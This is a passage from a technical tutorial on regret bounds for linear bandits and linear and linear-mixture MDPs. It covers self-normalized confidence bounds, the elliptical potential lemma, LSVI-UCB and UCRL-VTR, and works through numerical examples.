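This controls the noise in one direction x fixed beforehand. The most revealing direction is the one in which Z turned out large, which nobody knows in advance. The proof avoids choosing one by averaging Mₙ(x) over all x, weighted by a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance I/λ. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, and the Gaussian integral has a closed form:

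Mₙ = √(λᵈ / det Λ) · exp( ZᵀΛ⁻¹Z / (2R²) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ this stays below 1/δ forever, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

### What adaptive data cost

The textbook interval multiplies R·u(x) by √(2 log(2/δ)), or about 2.7 at 95% confidence. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the self-normalized bound can multiply it by 11. The self-normalized bound is wider partly because it covers all directions at once, which requires a factor of about √d even when the data are fixed in advance. But it is also wider for a single direction, and one might hope that a better proof would remove that difference.

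In general, regression on adaptively chosen data can't be as accurate as regression on fixed data. Lattimore proved this for a continuous-time version of the problem, where observations arrive as a stream. In his construction, d features appear equally often, and one more feature adapts to the outcomes. For any estimator of the adaptive feature's coefficient, the average squared error, in units of u(x)², is at least of order d·log(n/d). With fixed data it would be a constant. Discrete simulations agree with the theory, and the result also exposed an error in a sharper bound that Lattimore and Szepesvári had published in 2017.

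The features in this construction are chosen to make estimation hard, and a bandit algorithm may never choose such data. A proof that uses this fact would have to analyze the confidence intervals and the algorithm together. The standard proofs analyze them separately, which keeps the proofs simple and easy to reuse.

### The elliptical potential lemma

Confidence intervals limit how wrong the learner can be about an action in terms of its uncertainty norm. To bound regret, we also need to know how often the learner can choose actions with a large uncertainty norm. In the tabular case the pigeonhole argument answered this. The linear version is the elliptical potential lemma. For any sequence of features of length at most 1 and any λ ≥ 1,

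Σₜ uₜ(φₜ)² ≤ 2 log(det Λ_T / λᵈ) ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/(λd)), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where uₜ is the uncertainty norm just before round t and Λ_T is the Gram matrix after round T. Nothing in the statement is random, so the lemma holds however the learner picks its actions.

The proof tracks the determinant of Λ:

1. Adding an observation φ multiplies det Λ by exactly 1 + u(φ)². In coordinates where the old Λ is the identity matrix, the new observation stretches space by this factor in one direction and leaves the others alone.
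2. Multiplying over all rounds and taking logarithms gives log(det Λ_T / λᵈ) = Σₜ log(1 + uₜ(φₜ)²).
3. Since λ ≥ 1 and the features have length at most 1, each uₜ(φₜ)² is at most 1. For numbers z between 0 and 1, z ≤ 2 log(1 + z). This proves the first inequality.
4. The eigenvalues of Λ_T add up to its trace, which is at most λd + T. Their product is largest when they are all equal, so det Λ_T ≤ (λ + T/d)ᵈ. This proves the second.

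In the two-dimensional example, the eight observations along the first axis have squared uncertainties 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/8, which sum to 2.72. The determinant grows from 1 to 9, so the first bound is 2 log 9 ≈ 4.39. The second bound, which allows for the worst possible sequence, is 4 log 5 ≈ 6.44. The ninth observation, on the diagonal, multiplies the determinant by 1 + 0.745² ≈ 1.56, to 14.

A surprising observation increases the determinant sharply, but the determinant can grow only like Tᵈ, so the total surprise, measured by its logarithm, is at most about d·log T. The idea predates its use in bandit theory, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace it back at least to work on least squares by Lai, Robbins and Wei in 1979.

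### Regret of the linear bandit

The algorithm is the optimism of UCB-VI with a new bonus. In each round the learner plays the action with the largest value of

φᵀθ̂ + β·u(φ).

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call their version OFUL, and the name LinUCB is also common. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the two axes and the diagonal are the only actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1 (so R = 1/2), and B = 1. At 95% confidence, β is about 2.43. The first axis scores 0.8 + 0.81 = 1.61, the diagonal 0.57 + 1.81 = 2.38, and the second axis 2.43, so the learner tries the second axis, about which it has no data.

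If the confidence intervals hold, the scores are optimistic, so, as with UCB-VI, the regret in a round is at most the gap between the chosen action's score and its true value. That gap is at most 2β·u(φ), because the estimate may be too high by β·u(φ) and the bonus adds the same amount again. Adding up over T rounds, with β at its final and largest value, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the elliptical potential lemma give

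Regret(T) ≤ 2β Σₜ uₜ(φₜ) ≤ 2β √(T · Σₜ uₜ(φₜ)²) ≤ 2β √(2dT·log(1 + T/(λd))).

Since β is of order √d up to logarithms, the regret is Õ(d√T). One factor of √d comes from the width of the ellipsoid and the other from the lemma. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, which may be infinite.

With d = 10, R = 1/2, B = λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the regret bound is about 197,000 after a million rounds, or 0.2 per round. After 10,000 rounds it is 12,500, which is more than the largest possible regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a two-dimensional experiment, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that their algorithm had much lower regret than the earlier one of Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), although the bounds differ only by a factor of about √(log T). Halving the width of the confidence intervals can greatly reduce regret in practice without changing its rate.

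The learner also doesn't need to replan in every round. It can keep its estimate until det Λ has grown by a constant factor, much as MVP does until a visit count doubles. With a factor of 2, the example above needs at most 166 updates in a million rounds. In one experiment, updating less often cut computation by a factor of about 350 with similar regret.

### The matching lower bound

No algorithm can have worst-case regret below order d√T. To see why, let the actions be all vectors with entries ±1/√d, and let each entry of θ⋆ be +√(d/T) or −√(d/T), with signs picked at random. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The best action matches the sign of every entry of θ⋆, and each wrong sign adds 2/√T to that round's regret.

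Consider one coordinate, and suppose someone tells the learner all the other signs. Each round then yields one noisy observation of a number that is either 1/√T or −1/√T. After T rounds the average of these observations has a standard error of 1/√T, so the learner still guesses the sign wrong about 16% of the time, and more often before that. Summed over d coordinates and T rounds, the expected regret is at least

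d × T × 0.16 × 2/√T ≈ 0.3·d√T.

This cube has 2ᵈ actions. When there are far fewer, OFUL's guarantee is no longer the best possible. More complicated algorithms achieve regret of about √(dT log A) with A actions by arranging for some of their data to be independent, but according to Lattimore they generally perform worse in practice.

The rate d√T also holds for action sets without corners. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved it for a sphere of actions in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2008), and Banerjee and Gopalan extended the lower bound in *On the Minimax Regret for Linear Bandits* (2023) to the ℓp balls with 1 < p < ∞, which are rounded shapes between the cube and its dual.

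Algorithms that don't use optimism can also match the lower bound. When the actions fill an ellipsoid, the known optimistic algorithms cannot run in polynomial time, because finding the action with the highest score is a hard optimization problem. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) gives a fast, minimax optimal algorithm that estimates the length of θ⋆, explores for a time that depends on this length, and then commits to one action.

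### Visit counts as a special case

Suppose that every action has its own feature, so that φ has a single 1 in the position of that action and zeros elsewhere. Such features are called one-hot. Each φφᵀ then adds 1 to a single diagonal entry of Λ, so Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries N + λ, where N counts how often the learner has played each action. The ridge estimate for an action is its total reward divided by N + λ, and its uncertainty norm is

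u(φ) = 1/√(N + λ).

A tabular MDP fits this setting if each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA, and each step has its own Gram matrix. The Bellman backup averages values between 0 and H, so the noise has R = H/2, and the bonus β·u(φ) has the same H/√N form as the bonus in UCB-VI. Jamieson's lecture *Linear MDPs and Online RL* (2026) summarizes the step from tabular to linear methods as replacing 1/√N with the uncertainty norm. In the tabular case, the elliptical potential lemma reduces to the bound on Σ 1/N over visits used in the Bernstein analysis.

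But the general β is too large here. It contains a factor of about √(SA), because the ellipsoid has to cover every direction in d dimensions, including mixtures of state-action pairs that never occur. With 100 states and 4 actions this widens the bonus by a factor of about 20. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the factor by applying the self-normalized bound with d = 1 to each action separately and adding up the failure probabilities, which costs only a logarithm. For bandits with d separate actions and noise of size 1, this gives intervals of half-width

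√( (1 + N)/N² · (1 + 2 log(d√(1 + N)/δ)) ).

The width depends on N but not on the number of rounds played so far. As a result, once an action's interval has shrunk enough to rule it out, the learner never returns to it, and total regret stays bounded with probability at least 1 − δ. With two actions whose means differ by 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,070. This is consistent with Lai and Robbins's proof that expected regret must grow at least like log T, because the expectation includes the 5% of cases in which the learner may settle on the wrong action for good.

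### What the tools require

The mean of the outcome must be exactly linear in the features. Suppose action 1 has feature 1 and mean reward 0, while action 2 has feature 0.5 and mean reward 0.5. No single coefficient fits both. The score of action 2 is always half that of action 1, so the learner plays action 1 forever and, as it collects more data, becomes more confident that action 2 is worthless too. The general reason, given in Krishnamurthy's *Exploration with linear function approximation* (2022), is that regression still finds the best linear fit on average, but optimism needs an estimate that is accurate for each action.

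The bound requires the noise to have mean zero given everything that came before. This is a natural assumption in a bandit, because each reward is a fresh draw. When H > 1, the regression targets include the estimated value of the next state. As in UCB-VI, this estimate depends on the same data, so the bound no longer applies directly. Proofs for linear MDPs handle this with a covering argument, which takes a union bound over all the value functions the learner could have produced.

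The proofs depend on squared error. It gives ridge regression its closed form and makes the exponent in Mₙ(x) quadratic, so the Gaussian integral can be computed exactly. But squared error weights every observation equally, and the proofs use one bound R for all the noise, even when some outcomes are nearly deterministic. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) proves a Bernstein version of the concentration inequality that uses the variance of the noise as well as its range.

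## Linear MDPs and least-squares value iteration

A bandit learner only has to predict rewards. When an episode has more than one step, the learner also has to predict the value of the next state, and ridge regression can do this only if the expected value is linear in the features. This always holds in a linear MDP.

The learner knows a feature map φ that turns each state-action pair into d numbers. For each step h there are d unknown measures over next states, μₕ = (μₕ¹, …, μₕᵈ), and an unknown vector θₕ of d numbers, with

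Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′) and rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ

for all s, a and s′. A measure assigns a weight to each state. The weights may be negative, as long as every combination φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ is a probability distribution. By convention, the features have length at most 1, while θₕ and the vector of the measures' total weights have length at most √d. Jamieson explains that the √d comes from the tabular case: with one feature per state-action pair, each of the d measures has total weight 1, so the vector of totals has length exactly √d.

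*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin et al., 2019) traces this model to Bradtke and Barto (1996) and Melo and Ribeiro (2007), who did not bound the number of samples needed. *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (Yang and Wang, 2019) proves an optimal sample bound for learners with a generative model, under an extra condition on the features. Jin et al. then give the first algorithm with run time and sample size polynomial in d and H that explores a linear MDP without a generative model.

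### Any function backs up to a linear one

Let f be any bounded function of the next state. Then

E[ f(s′) | s,a ] = Σ f(s′)·φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′), summed over s′,

 = φ(s,a)ᵀw_f, with w_f = Σ f(s′)μₕ(s′).

The vector w_f does not depend on s or a, so the expected value of f is linear in φ(s,a). With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. Since the reward is linear too, the Bellman backup of f is φ(s,a)ᵀ(θₕ + w_f).

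The proof uses only the fact that f is bounded. Since f can be the value function of any policy, Qₕ^π is linear in φ for every policy π, with a weight vector of length at most 2H√d. The value functions are usually not linear, because they take a maximum over actions.

A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one-hot features, so d = SA and each measure is one row of the transition table.

In another example, the features of each state-action pair are probabilities that sum to 1, and each μₕⁱ can be any probability distribution over next states. Brantley and Kakade, in *Linear MDPs*, compare this case to a topic model, in which every document is a mixture of topics. Here the learner knows the mixing proportions of every state-action pair but not the topics μₕⁱ.

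Suppose the state is a patient's full medical record and the action is a treatment. For each record and treatment, the learner knows the probability of a good or a bad response, but not which records tend to follow each response. If φ = (0.7, 0.3), the next record comes from one unknown distribution with probability 0.7 and from another with probability 0.3. If a value function V averages 8 over the records that follow a good response and 3 over those that follow a bad one, the expected next value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. Another treatment with φ = (0.4, 0.6) has an expected next value of 5. Even if there are more possible records than patients, the learner has to estimate only the two numbers 8 and 3 for this V, and data from every patient help with both.

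### LSVI-UCB

Jin and colleagues' algorithm is LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Least-squares value iteration is a classical method that replaces each exact Bellman backup by a regression, and the new part is the bonus. Before episode k, the learner starts with V̂ = 0 after the last step and works backwards. At each step h it does the following:

1. Compute the Gram matrix Λₕ = λI + Σ φφᵀ from the state-action pairs of the k−1 earlier episodes at step h. The paper sets λ = 1.
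2. Turn each earlier episode into one regression example. The input is the feature vector of the state-action pair at step h, and the target is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state,
 y = rₕ + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′).
3. Fit these targets by ridge regression, which gives ŵₕ = Λₕ⁻¹ Σ φy.
4. Add the bonus and cap the result at H:
 Q̂ₕ(s,a) = min{ φ(s,a)ᵀŵₕ + β·uₕ(s,a), H }, where uₕ(s,a) is the uncertainty norm of φ(s,a) under Λₕ.
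5. Set V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s,a).

Then it plays the episode, always choosing the action with the largest Q̂.

The vector ŵₕ and the matrix Λₕ determine Q̂ₕ everywhere, so the fourth and fifth lines do not require a loop over states. The learner evaluates Q̂ₕ only at the states it has visited in the past and those it meets during the episode. The second line reuses the rewards and next states of earlier episodes, but the learner recomputes every target because V̂ₕ₊₁ changes after every episode.

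If H = 1, there is no next state, so LSVI-UCB is the optimistic linear bandit algorithm. With one-hot features, it is UCB-VI with estimates shrunk slightly toward zero and a larger bonus.

The cap in the fourth line is essential to the guarantee. True values never exceed H, so capping preserves optimism. The cap also keeps the targets within a range of order H, and β has to be proportional to this range. Without the cap, each backward step could add a bonus of order d times the current range, so the range could grow by a factor of about d per step and about dᴴ over the episode.

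### Why the bonus does no harm

The function V̂ₕ₊₁ contains a square root from the bonus, a maximum over actions and a cap, so it is not linear in any useful sense. It is also the regression target at step h. This may seem to be a problem for a learner that fits linear functions, because regression on a target whose mean is not linear can lead the learner to play a bad action forever, as the misspecified bandit example showed.

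This can't happen in a linear MDP. The regression at step h only has to represent the average of V̂ₕ₊₁ over next states, not V̂ₕ₊₁ itself, and this average is exactly linear in φ as a function of the current state and action. In the medical example, however complicated V̂ₕ₊₁ is, it has one average over the records that follow a good response and another over those that follow a bad response, and the regression estimates these two numbers. Jamieson notes that an assumption covering only linear functions would not be enough, because V̂ₕ₊₁ is not linear (a later section shows how the bonus fails under such weaker assumptions).

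### Targets that depend on the data

The self-normalized bound does not apply directly to these targets, because V̂ₕ₊₁ is not fixed in advance. The learner computes it from later steps of the same past episodes, starting with the next states s′ that appear in the targets.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose the next state is drawn uniformly from 1,000 states, and the learner has taken this step ten times and reached ten different states. Suppose also that one visit lowers a state's estimated value from H to H/2, while unvisited states keep their optimistic value H. The true average of V̂ₕ₊₁ over next states is then 0.995H, but all ten regression targets are H/2, because the learner evaluates V̂ₕ₊₁ at exactly the states where its own data have lowered it.

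For tabular MDPs, Azar and colleagues dealt with this by splitting V̂ₕ₊₁ into V⋆ₕ₊₁, which does not depend on the data, and a remainder. Jin and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds for every value function the algorithm could possibly produce. All of these have the form

V(s) = min{ H, maxₐ [ φ(s,a)ᵀw + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)) ] },

so for a given β, a vector w of d numbers and a d × d matrix Λ determine the whole function, no matter how many states there are. There are still infinitely many such functions, and a union bound works only for finitely many. A covering argument gets around this:

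1. Choose a finite list of N functions such that every function of this form is within a small distance ε of one on the list, at all states at once. A fine grid over the entries of w and of the matrix β²Λ⁻¹ provides such a list, since neither the maximum over actions nor the cap can enlarge a difference between two functions.
2. Apply the self-normalized bound to each function on the list, with failure probability δ/N. The list does not depend on the data, so the bound is valid for each function, and with probability at least 1 − δ it holds for all N together.
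3. Replace V̂ₕ₊₁ by the nearest function on the list. This changes each target by at most ε. With k past episodes, ε = dH/k is small enough for the extra error to be no larger in order than the bound itself.

The price is that log(N/δ) replaces log(1/δ). Jin and colleagues show that

log N ≤ d·log(1 + 4L/ε) + d²·log(1 + 8√d·B²/(λε²)),

where L is the largest possible length of w and B the largest possible β. The first term comes from the d entries of w, and the second from the d² entries of the matrix.

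For a single fixed function, the squared error bound is of order H²d, up to logarithms. The cover raises it to H²d², so β goes from order H√d to order Hd. Krishnamurthy attributes this extra factor of √d to a union bound over roughly exp(d²) value functions. The matrix in V̂ₕ₊₁ comes only from the bonus. Without the bonus, a cover would need only the d entries of w, so log N would be of order d and the extra √d would disappear. The bonus therefore leaves the regression problems linear but widens the confidence intervals.

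For d = 10, H = 10, a million episodes and 95% confidence, the constants in Jin and colleagues' proof make β about 1,400, compared with about 250 for a fixed value function. Since no value can exceed 10, the cap applies until the uncertainty norm drops below about 1/140, which takes about 20,000 observations in the same direction.

### The regret bound

Once the confidence bound holds for all value functions, optimism follows by the same backward induction as for UCB-VI, with β·u as the bonus.

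As in the linear bandit, the estimate and the bonus together overshoot by at most 2β·u, here at every step. Unrolling this through the episode gives

Regret(K) ≤ 2β Σₖ Σₕ uₕ(sₕᵏ,aₕᵏ) + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and adds only about H√(HK), up to logarithms. Each step has its own Gram matrix, so the elliptical potential lemma applies to each step separately. By the lemma and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainty norms at one step add up to at most √(2dK·log(1 + K/d)). There are H steps, and β is of order dH, so the regret is of order

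dH × H × √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K)

up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues write this as √(d³H³T), with T = KH.

| | UCB-VI, Hoeffding bonus | LSVI-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | H/√N | dH·u |
| Total of 1/√N or u at one step over K episodes | √(SAK) | √(dK) |
| Regret, up to logarithms | √(H⁴SAK) | √(d³H⁴K) |

Neither S nor A appears in the bound. At the end of the tabular section, a problem with 30 on/off switches, 4 actions and 10 steps needed about 4 trillion episodes for ε = 1. If the same problem is a linear MDP with d = 30, the formula d³H⁴/ε² gives 270 million, about 16,000 times fewer. (Jin and colleagues put the number of episodes at d³H³/ε², but their regret bound implies H⁴.)

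On a problem without such structure, the comparison favors the tabular method. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, one-hot features have d = 400, and the formula gives 640 billion episodes, against 400,000 for the best tabular method. Most of this gap is a factor of d². One d comes from the wide ellipsoid, as in the bandit case, and the other from the union bound, which covers value functions the algorithm will probably never produce.

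The constants are also large. For d = 10 and H = 10, the proof's bound falls below the trivial bound HK only after about 5 billion episodes.

Later algorithms use weighted regression to reduce the factor d³ to d², which is the best possible, and to remove one factor of H. Jin and colleagues had already expected a Bernstein bonus to save a factor of √H in the regret.

The run time does not depend on S either. At each step of each episode, the learner evaluates Q̂ₕ₊₁ for all A actions at every past next state, and each evaluation takes about d² operations because of the bonus. The total is of order d²AKT, which grows with the square of the number of episodes because the learner goes through its entire history in every episode. For the 30-switch problem with 270 million episodes, this comes to about 10²¹ operations. The algorithm also has to store the features of every action at every state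 it has visited, which requires memory for on the order of dAT numbers.

### Why the transition law never has to be learned

A linear MDP can have infinitely many unknown weights, and even the 30-switch problem has about a billion per measure and step. Jin and colleagues point out that no algorithm can estimate such a transition law to within a small total variation distance from finitely many samples. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

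Suppose the next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the learner does. After n observations, the natural estimate of the transition law puts all its weight on the n observed numbers. The true law gives these numbers probability zero, so the total variation distance between the estimate and the true law is 1, the largest possible, however large n is. But for any fixed function V between 0 and H, the average of V over the n observations is within about H/√n of its true average.

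LSVI-UCB implicitly uses an estimate of this kind. Its prediction φᵀŵₕ contains a weighted sum of V̂ₕ₊₁ over the next states in the data, with weights that depend on how the features of the current pair relate to those of past pairs. These weights give a very poor estimate of the transition law, but the weighted sum is an accurate estimate of the average of V̂ₕ₊₁. Brantley and Kakade make the same point about planning, where the learner only needs the expected value of the one function it is using at each step, and d numbers are enough to represent that.

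The uniform bound over value functions completes the argument. The estimate cannot be accurate for all functions, since a function that equals 0 at the n observed numbers and H everywhere else has an estimated average of 0 and a true average of H. But the functions that LSVI-UCB can produce depend on only d + d² parameters, so they are not flexible enough to single out the observed states when the number of episodes is much larger than d². In the example with 1,000 next states, the value function could single out the observed states because a table of 1,000 states needs at least 1,000 features and the learner had only ten episodes.

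Jin and colleagues call LSVI-UCB model-free in this sense, although it has to keep all its past transitions, unlike tabular Q-learning.

### Offline learning subtracts the bonus

An offline learner can't correct an overestimate by collecting more data, so a bonus would only steer it toward actions that its dataset barely covers. Ignoring uncertainty isn't safe either, because if a dataset contains many actions tried once each, the one with the highest observed reward probably owes much of its lead to luck. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) runs the same backward regressions once, on a fixed dataset of K episodes, and subtracts β·u where LSVI-UCB adds it. With high probability, the resulting value estimate is no higher than the true value of the policy it recommends. The loss of that policy is then at most the gap between V⋆ and the estimate, and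 unrolling this gap along the path of the *optimal* policy bounds the loss by 2β times the expected sum of the uncertainty norms on that path. The data therefore only need to cover what the optimal policy does, not bad actions. If the amount of data in the feature directions along the optimal path grows in proportion to K, the loss is of order √(d³H⁴/K), the same as the average regret of LSVI-UCB. Up to factors of d and H, no offline algorithm can do better. But if the data come from swimmers who always went left, the uncertainty along the optimal path never shrinks, and the bound stays too large to be useful.

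### How much of the assumption is necessary

Linear transitions are a strong assumption, and one might hope to replace it with something milder, such as the requirement that Bellman backups turn linear functions into linear functions. Jin and colleagues prove that one natural version of this requirement is no milder at all. Their Proposition 5.1 concerns the backup under a fixed policy π, which maps a function Q to

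rₕ(s,a) + E[ Q(s′, π(s′)) ], with s′ drawn from Pₕ(·|s,a).

Suppose there are finitely many states, and every state has at least two actions with different features. If the backup under *every* policy maps every linear function of φ to a linear function of φ, then the transition probabilities must be linear in φ.

The proof is short. Pick any state x and two actions a₁ and a₂ whose features at x differ. Because they differ, some linear function Q = φᵀw has Q(x,a₁) − Q(x,a₂) = 1. Now take two policies that agree everywhere except at x, where one plays a₁ and the other a₂, and subtract their backups of Q. The rewards cancel, and so do all next states other than x. What remains is the probability of moving to x,

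Pₕ(x|s,a) × [ Q(x,a₁) − Q(x,a₂) ] = Pₕ(x|s,a).

Both backups are linear in φ by assumption, so their difference is too. The same argument applies to every state x, so the whole transition law is linear in φ.

The result relies heavily on the words "every policy", since its proof compares two policies that differ at a single state. A value-based algorithm needs less, because it backs up each function using only that function's greedy policy. The closure of linear functions under greedy backups, known as Bellman completeness, does not force the transitions to be linear. The proof for LSVI-UCB uses linear backups only for the family of functions in its covering argument, which have a maximum, a bonus and a cap. Krishnamurthy notes that even this weaker condition excludes the linear quadratic regulator, the standard model of control theory, in which the next state is a linear function of the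 current state and action plus noise, and the costs are quadratic.

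## Linear mixture MDPs and regression on predicted values

In a linear MDP, the learner knows the features of every state-action pair but not which next states each pair leads to. Often people already know a good deal about these transitions. For example, an engineer may have several simulators of the same robot, each accurate in some respects, and only need to learn how to weight them. The linear mixture MDP describes problems of this kind.

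The learner knows d transition laws P₁, …, P_d, and the true law at step h is a weighted sum of them:

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ θₕⁱ·Pᵢ(s′|s,a) = φ(s′|s,a)ᵀθₕ, summed over i = 1, …, d.

The vector φ(s′|s,a) lists the probabilities of s′ under the d laws, so this feature map also takes the next state as an argument. The unknown θₕ is a vector of d weights with norm at most B. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020) allow negative weights and components, as long as the sum is a probability distribution. Zhou, He and Gu (2020) call the same model a "linear kernel MDP" in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping*.

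### Simulators, queues and bilinear models

*Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) combines simulators with weights that may differ between parts of the state space. With five simulators and a known division of the state space into four regions, the learner has to find 20 weights. The learner must know every simulator, because if even one were unknown, it would face an arbitrary MDP and the number of samples would grow with SA.

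A network of queues with unknown arrival and service rates fits the model approximately. Cut time into short slots, and suppose that in each slot a job arrives with probability p and the job in service finishes with probability q. If p and q are small enough to neglect the chance that both happen at once, the law of the next queue length is

(same length) + p·(one longer − same length) + q·(one shorter − same length).

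The weights are 1, p and q. The last two components are signed, which is one reason to allow negative values. A network of 20 such queues has 41 weights. If each queue can hold 100 jobs, the network has about 10⁴⁰ states. Shorter slots improve the approximation but increase the number of steps per episode.

Yang and Wang (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space*, assume that

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀMψ(s′),

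where the learner knows d₁ features of the state-action pair and d₂ features of the next state, but not the d₁ × d₂ matrix M. Each product φᵢ(s,a)ψⱼ(s′) is one component, so d = d₁d₂. This bilinear model is also a linear MDP with d₁ features, because Mψ(s′) is a vector of d₁ measures.

### One set of weights for every value function

The expected value of the next state is

E[ V(s′) | s,a ] = Σ V(s′)·φ(s′|s,a)ᵀθₕ = φ_V(s,a)ᵀθₕ, with φ_V(s,a) = Σ V(s′)·φ(s′|s,a),

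where both sums run over s′. The i-th entry of φ_V(s,a) is the expected next value if Pᵢ were the true law. The learner can compute it, since it knows Pᵢ and chooses V itself. By convention φ_V has length at most 1 when V lies between 0 and 1, so its length is at most H for the values that occur in an episode.

In the patient example for linear MDPs, the learner knew the chances 0.7 and 0.3 and had to estimate the average values 8 and 3. Suppose instead that it has two simulators of how medical records develop and doesn't know how to weigh them. For one patient and treatment, the average next value is 8 in the first simulator and 3 in the second, so φ_V = (8, 3). If the true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the expected next value is 6.5. For another patient with φ_V = (4, 6), the expected next value is 4.6. From these two expected values, the learner can solve for the two weights.

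The weights do not depend on V, so they stay the same if the learner later adopts a better value function. If the first patient has φ_V = (2, 9) under the new function, the expected next value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. Every observation therefore helps to estimate the same d weights, whichever value function the learner was using at the time. In a linear MDP, by contrast, the coefficients w_f belong to one function f, so a new value function needs a new regression on new targets.

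### UCRL-VTR

Earlier model-based methods fitted their models to the observed next states. MatrixRL, Yang and Wang's algorithm for the bilinear model, estimates M by ridge regression on the next states' features ψ(s′). UCRL-VTR (upper confidence reinforcement learning with value-targeted regression) instead fits the weights to the estimated value of the next state, a single number. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced the method for linear mixtures, and Ayoub and colleagues extended it to nonlinear families of models.

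The version below is for linear mixtures with laws that vary by step. It keeps a Gram matrix Λₕ, which starts at λI, and a vector cₕ, which starts at zero. In each episode the learner does the following:

1. Plan backwards from V̂ = 0 after the last step, with θ̂ₕ = Λₕ⁻¹cₕ. For every state and action, compute x = φ_V̂(s,a) from the next step's V̂ and set
 Q̂ₕ(s,a) = min{ rₕ(s,a) + xᵀθ̂ₕ + β·uₕ(x), H },
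 where uₕ(x) is the uncertainty norm of x under Λₕ. Then V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s,a).
2. Play the episode, always choosing the action with the largest Q̂.
3. At each step h, take the input x = φ_V̂(s,a) of the pair just visited and the target y = V̂ₕ₊₁(s′). Add xxᵀ to Λₕ and xy to cₕ.

At each step h, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θₕ lie in the ellipsoid of points within Λₕ-norm distance β of θ̂ₕ. This is the linear bandit's β with R = H/2. The largest value of xᵀθ over the ellipsoid is xᵀθ̂ₕ + β·uₕ(x), so adding the bonus β·uₕ(x) is equivalent to evaluating each state-action pair with the most favorable weights in the ellipsoid.

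Ayoub and colleagues chose a single model for the whole episode, the one in the confidence set with the highest optimal value at the starting state. Finding this model is computationally intractable in general. The algorithm above instead chooses favorable weights separately for each state-action pair, so it can plan by backward induction. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* shows that this change does not worsen the rate.

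### Why the targets cause no bias

LSVI-UCB recomputes all its targets with the latest value function, which depends on the next states in those same targets. Its proof therefore needs a covering argument. UCRL-VTR leaves old targets alone. The learner computes the value function for episode j before the episode starts, and the environment draws the next state afterwards. Given everything that came before, the difference

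V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − φ_V̂(s,a)ᵀθₕ

has mean zero, so the self-normalized bound applies exactly as in a linear bandit.

In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely next states, all of LSVI-UCB's targets were H/2, far below the true average. UCRL-VTR evaluates each next state with the value function from before the visit. In the tenth episode, nine states have the lower value H/2 and the rest still have H. The next state is one of those nine with probability 0.009, so the expected target is 0.9955H, the true average of that value function.

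The current V̂, which the learner plans with, does depend on all past data. This does no harm because the ellipsoid bounds the error of xᵀθ̂ₕ for every vector x at once, including vectors chosen after seeing the data. So the proof needs no list of possible value functions, and β is of order H√d, where LSVI-UCB has dH. (Ayoub and colleagues' general theorem does use a cover, but of the family of models. For d weights, the logarithm of its size is only about d.)

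The learner can estimate the weights even when its early value functions are wrong, because E[V̂(s′)] = φ_V̂ᵀθ holds for every function V̂. It loses information only if V̂ has the same expected value under different laws. In the patient example, if φ_V̂ = (5, 5) and the weights are known to sum to 1, the expected next value is 5 whatever the weights are. Regression on the next value then gives no information about the weights, but the learner doesn't need them for that prediction.

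### The regret and its dependence on H

Ayoub and colleagues assume that the transition law is the same at every step. Their abstract gives a regret of d√(H³T), while their Corollary 2 gives d√(H³K). Since T = KH, the first is larger by a factor of √H. Theorem 1, from which the corollary follows, settles the matter. Its leading term is

4√( d·β²·K(H−1) ),

with β² of order H²d up to logarithms. (In the theorem, d is the eluder dimension, a measure of complexity that for linear mixtures equals the number of weights up to logarithms.) Substituting gives

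4√( d · H²d · KH ) = 4d√(H³K) = 4dH√T.

So the corollary holds when every step has the same transition law. In that case, the algorithm pools the data from all H steps into one regression with KH observations.

If the law varies by step, each step has its own weights and only K observations. Take λ = H², which makes up for the longer features. The elliptical potential lemma then bounds the total uncertainty at one step by about √(dK), and there are H steps, so the regret is of order

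H√d × H × √(dK) = d√(H⁴K) = d√(H³T).

This is the formula in the abstract. A footnote in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* confirms the extra factor of √H when the transition law varies between steps of an episode.

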